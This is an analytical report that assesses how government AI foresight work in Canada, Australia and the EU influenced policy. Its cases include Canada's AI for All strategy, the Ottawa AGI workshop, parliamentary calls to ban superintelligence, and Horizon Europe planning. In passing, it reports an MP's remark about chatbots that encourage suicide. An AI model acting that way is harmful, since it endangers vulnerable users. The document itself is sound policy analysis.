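The government built its AI strategy mainly on a public consultation and an expert task force. In October 2025 ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, consulted Canadians for 30 days on adopting AI safely, helping Canadian AI companies grow, strengthening the country's own digital infrastructure, and building trust and skills. According to ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026), more than 11,300 people and organisations responded, the most in the department's history, and task force members delivered 32 reports.

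None of the four subjects is about how capable AI might become. Respondents could raise AGI under "safety", but the department asked how to achieve goals it had already chosen. In a foresight exercise, it would have asked whether those goals would still make sense if AI changed. The strategy has much the same themes as the consultation.

The way government is organised may also have limited the foresight work's influence. Policy Horizons Canada reports through the employment department, whereas the strategy came from the minister for AI and his officials at ISED. Policy Horizons did run its AI work as an interdepartmental project, which gave other departments a chance to learn from it, but it would take a briefing note or an official's account to show that anyone used it.

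In *AI for All*, the Government of Canada thanks its 28-member task force and everyone who took part in the consultation. The strategy cites Statistics Canada, an OECD survey of workers, an international study of trust in AI and a medical journal. It mentions neither Policy Horizons Canada, the government's own foresight unit, nor the Ottawa workshop. Because the strategy names so many other sources, the unit's absence is fairly good evidence that its work was not central to the strategy.

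The task force could influence policy more directly. Its members included Taylor Owen, whose theme was safe AI and public trust. His *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* gave priority to citizens' safety, reliable information and democratic legitimacy, and proposed pursuing them mostly through amended laws on online harms and consumer privacy. The strategy promises new laws in both areas. Owen was working from existing proposals, so the government might have promised these laws without him, but ministers had at least asked for his advice on this strategy.

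As far as the public evidence shows, *AI for All* does not mention the Canadian scenarios. Officials may have read them while drafting it, since Policy Horizons Canada published them four months earlier and offered them as tools for decision makers. But by the time the scenarios came out, the consultation was over and its questions had already determined much of the agenda. A foresight unit would have a better chance of influencing the next update if it published before the department decided what to ask.

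### Readers of the Canadian reports

The 2024 disruptions survey reached at least one member of Parliament within days. New Democrat MP Carol Hughes goes through its ten leading disruptions in a column on her website, *Disruptions on the Horizons Report Gives Us a Guide* (2024), and calls the survey a "fascinating thought experiment". She concludes that Canada should regulate AI "before it becomes an immense problem later", adapt to climate change and protect the healthcare system.

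This is use in debate, because Hughes, an elected politician, relied on the report to argue for action. It is a mild case, since she mentions AI regulation in only part of one sentence and does not say what the rules should be. She also treats the disruptions as a forecast, describing them as problems Canada "will likely need to deal with", though she later notes that they are theoretical.

Amell's thoughtful summary of the 2025 AI report shows that the report was useful to a specialist audience, but she does not trace any effect on government. She connects the unit's warning about AI-powered attacks with the national cyber threat assessment, and considers what AI means for people who publish research openly. Libraries and archives already have trouble with automated programs that collect training data and overload their websites.

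The Ottawa workshop's most prominent citation came after the strategy. Because the strategy did not address security and military questions, Policy Forum Politique (2026), a series on Canadian national security, asked four experts what security risks and benefits of AI the government should consider. One of them, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, cited the workshop to argue that the strategy was too narrow. He wanted the government to treat loss of control, concentrated power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse as national interests, each with a mandate and a budget.

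Devlen also answers the objection that Canada need not plan for AGI because it will not build it. He argues that a country that will depend on other people's systems has all the more reason to influence the rules while it can. This is a good reply for diplomacy and emergency planning.

Devlen's account gives the workshop some authority that it did not have. He writes that the Privy Council Office co-hosted an exercise that "concluded governments must prepare now" for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do call this the overarching finding, but their paper does not necessarily represent the views of the participants' organisations. A reader of Devlen's account could easily think that the prime minister's department had reached this conclusion.

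Devlen's article counts as use in debate, but it is also evidence against a stronger grade, because he cites the workshop to show what the government left out. He hopes that Canada's forthcoming National Security Strategy will cover these risks, which would provide a second test of the workshop's influence. If the strategy included international limits on how far countries automate, that would be a much more distinctive link to the workshop paper than a general reference to AI and security, which would prove little.

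Foresight work can also influence policy through the people who took part in it. Matthew da Mota helped run the workshop but did not mention it in his article for the same edition of Policy Forum Politique. He warned that relying too much on AI in the military creates new dangers, while relying on it too little gives rivals an advantage, which is close to the main dilemma of the Precarious Precipice scenario. If he had been an official drafting a cabinet memo, the workshop could have influenced policy without being cited.

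### Parliament and superintelligence

The workshop's greatest apparent success is the call by members of Parliament and senators to make superintelligence a national security priority. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" agreement that would prohibit superintelligent AI. Devlen puts the number of supporters at more than thirty, from several parties. ControlAI lists twelve by name, including the Liberals Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, along with an endorsement by Martin Champoux on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the larger total must include the Bloc's members as a group.

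The proposal resembles the Ottawa paper's idea of preventing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, though the campaign's ban covers superintelligence and not AGI. ControlAI supports its case with warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies, and does not mention government foresight.

Briefings by ControlAI, a campaign group, are a more direct explanation for the call. The group says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, equivalent to over a quarter of the 448 seats in the two houses. A personal meeting with someone who asks for a signature is a more likely cause than a closed workshop. The call therefore shows that superintelligence had reached Canadian politics, but it is not evidence that the foresight work was taken up.

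Parliament was already hearing similar arguments from elsewhere. On 26 January 2026, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada told the House of Commons ethics committee that AI smarter than humans might be two to five years away (*ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2026). He asked MPs to make it a cabinet priority, start international talks, make Canada more resilient to its effects and hold public hearings across the country. He based these recommendations on his organisation's October 2025 white paper.

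The MPs' replies showed the same disagreement as the foresight reports. Mr. Barrett suggested that they might first have to tackle present harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide. Mr. Thériault asked whether countries would eventually have to stop the development of systems more powerful than their defences.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's paper cites work from February 2026, so the final version of its scenarios could not have influenced the witness or the MPs at the January hearing. They might have heard about the workshop from someone who was there.

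### Australia's briefing and CSIRO's jobs study

The influence of Australia's 2023 briefing on policy is hard to judge because it contains no recommendations to compare with later rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet meant it to provide a base for later policy and deliberately left recommendations out. Senior officials did know about the project, since the department heads had endorsed its topic.

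Any influence would most likely appear in later rules on how Australian agencies use AI. Similar wording on integrity or better services would be weak evidence, since most governments want both. The briefing's more distinctive ideas are that AI should not replace empathy and that people who struggle with AI services should get long-term help. It is unclear whether either idea reached the rules, and a direct citation would be stronger evidence than a similar phrase.

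The government announced the series of regular long-term reports, which the law now requires, in October 2022, eight months before the pilot began. Ministers therefore did not get the idea from the pilot, though officials may have learned from it how to produce such a report.

The British government's case study *Future of work in 2035* describes the impact of CSIRO's 2016 report on jobs. It credits the report with inspiring "policy and strategic initiatives" for a digital workforce and with informing the plans of public and private organisations, but it doesn't name any specific policy. The case study's more specific evidence is about publicity. The employment minister launched the report at the Sydney Opera House, and more than 100 newspaper articles covered it.

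The School of International Futures also wrote this case study, and the study of jobs made no specific policy recommendations that anyone could check. The grade is therefore a mention, with a claim of official use that outsiders cannot verify. The claim would be easy to strengthen by naming one training programme and asking the officials who designed it what they took from CSIRO.

Judging by the case study's emphasis, the ideas that lasted were digital literacy, creativity, communication, and how people and machines might work together "rather than the latter replacing the former". The case study leaves out the near-total automation in two of CSIRO's scenarios. A government could have used it to justify more computer training while ignoring the possibility of automation that would make that training much less useful.

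### From the AGI paper to the Horizon Europe plan

In the EU, the clearest uptake of foresight work is by other foresight practitioners. The EU's fundamental rights agency based its own future scenarios on the Joint Research Centre's, and the Commission used items from the ESPAS horizon scans in its 2025 foresight report. Both uses are official, but they also show how foresight can circulate among specialists for years without reaching the people who write laws and budgets.

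Jerome Glenn's 2023 paper on AGI had a more practical purpose, because the Commission asked him to write it for Horizon Europe's strategic plan for 2025 to 2027. The request shows that somebody at the Commission already thought AGI might matter for research policy, so Glenn can take credit only for what he added to that interest.

The Commission's larger foresight study followed in December 2023 and supported the same plan. It still included AGI as a possible disruption, but whereas Glenn had called for putting governance first, the study favoured exploring many directions and expanding them quickly. One of the final chapter's writers worked for the Commission, so at least one official advising on the plan was familiar with the subject.

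That is enough for official use. A changed decision would have to appear in the strategic plan or the research calls that followed, for example as money for auditing AGI or for studying the initial conditions that Glenn considered decisive. Support for "trustworthy AI" would not be enough, because the EU was already committed to it. The plan could also have adopted the study's preference for many small experiments, and AGI would then have influenced research policy in a way that Glenn did not intend.

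The Commission began writing publicly about AGI in its April 2025 action plan. Glenn was probably not the source, because AI companies were already talking about AGI constantly, and the Commission adopted AGI as a goal without his condition that governance should come first.

### From the science workshop to the strategy for AI in science

The workshop on AI in science had a firmer place in the policy process, because foresight was part of the scientific advice from the beginning. Margrethe Vestager had requested the advice, and its outline listed "vision and foresight" as the first key area and set a deadline of the end of 2023. According to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' published record, the workshop in October was the response.

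This also counts as official use, and the evidence is stronger than for Glenn's paper. A senior politician had asked for the advice, and the institution that provided it had also organised the workshop. The advisors delivered their full advice in 2024, and the Commission's strategy for AI in science followed in October 2025.

It is harder to say which of the workshop's ideas were kept at each step. Longer grants and better access to data are common requests in research policy, so finding them in the strategy would be very weak evidence of the workshop's influence. A European AI institute is a more specific idea, but other scientists had also campaigned for one. The best evidence would be a budget for "crazy ideas" or labels that separate human from synthetic data.

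The workshop's assumptions matter as much as its proposals. If the strategy drew on the workshop's preference for specialised models, it may also reflect the participants' low expectations of general-purpose AI, which now look outdated. In that case, the workshop would have influenced policy, and the Commission would have reason to reconsider the decision.
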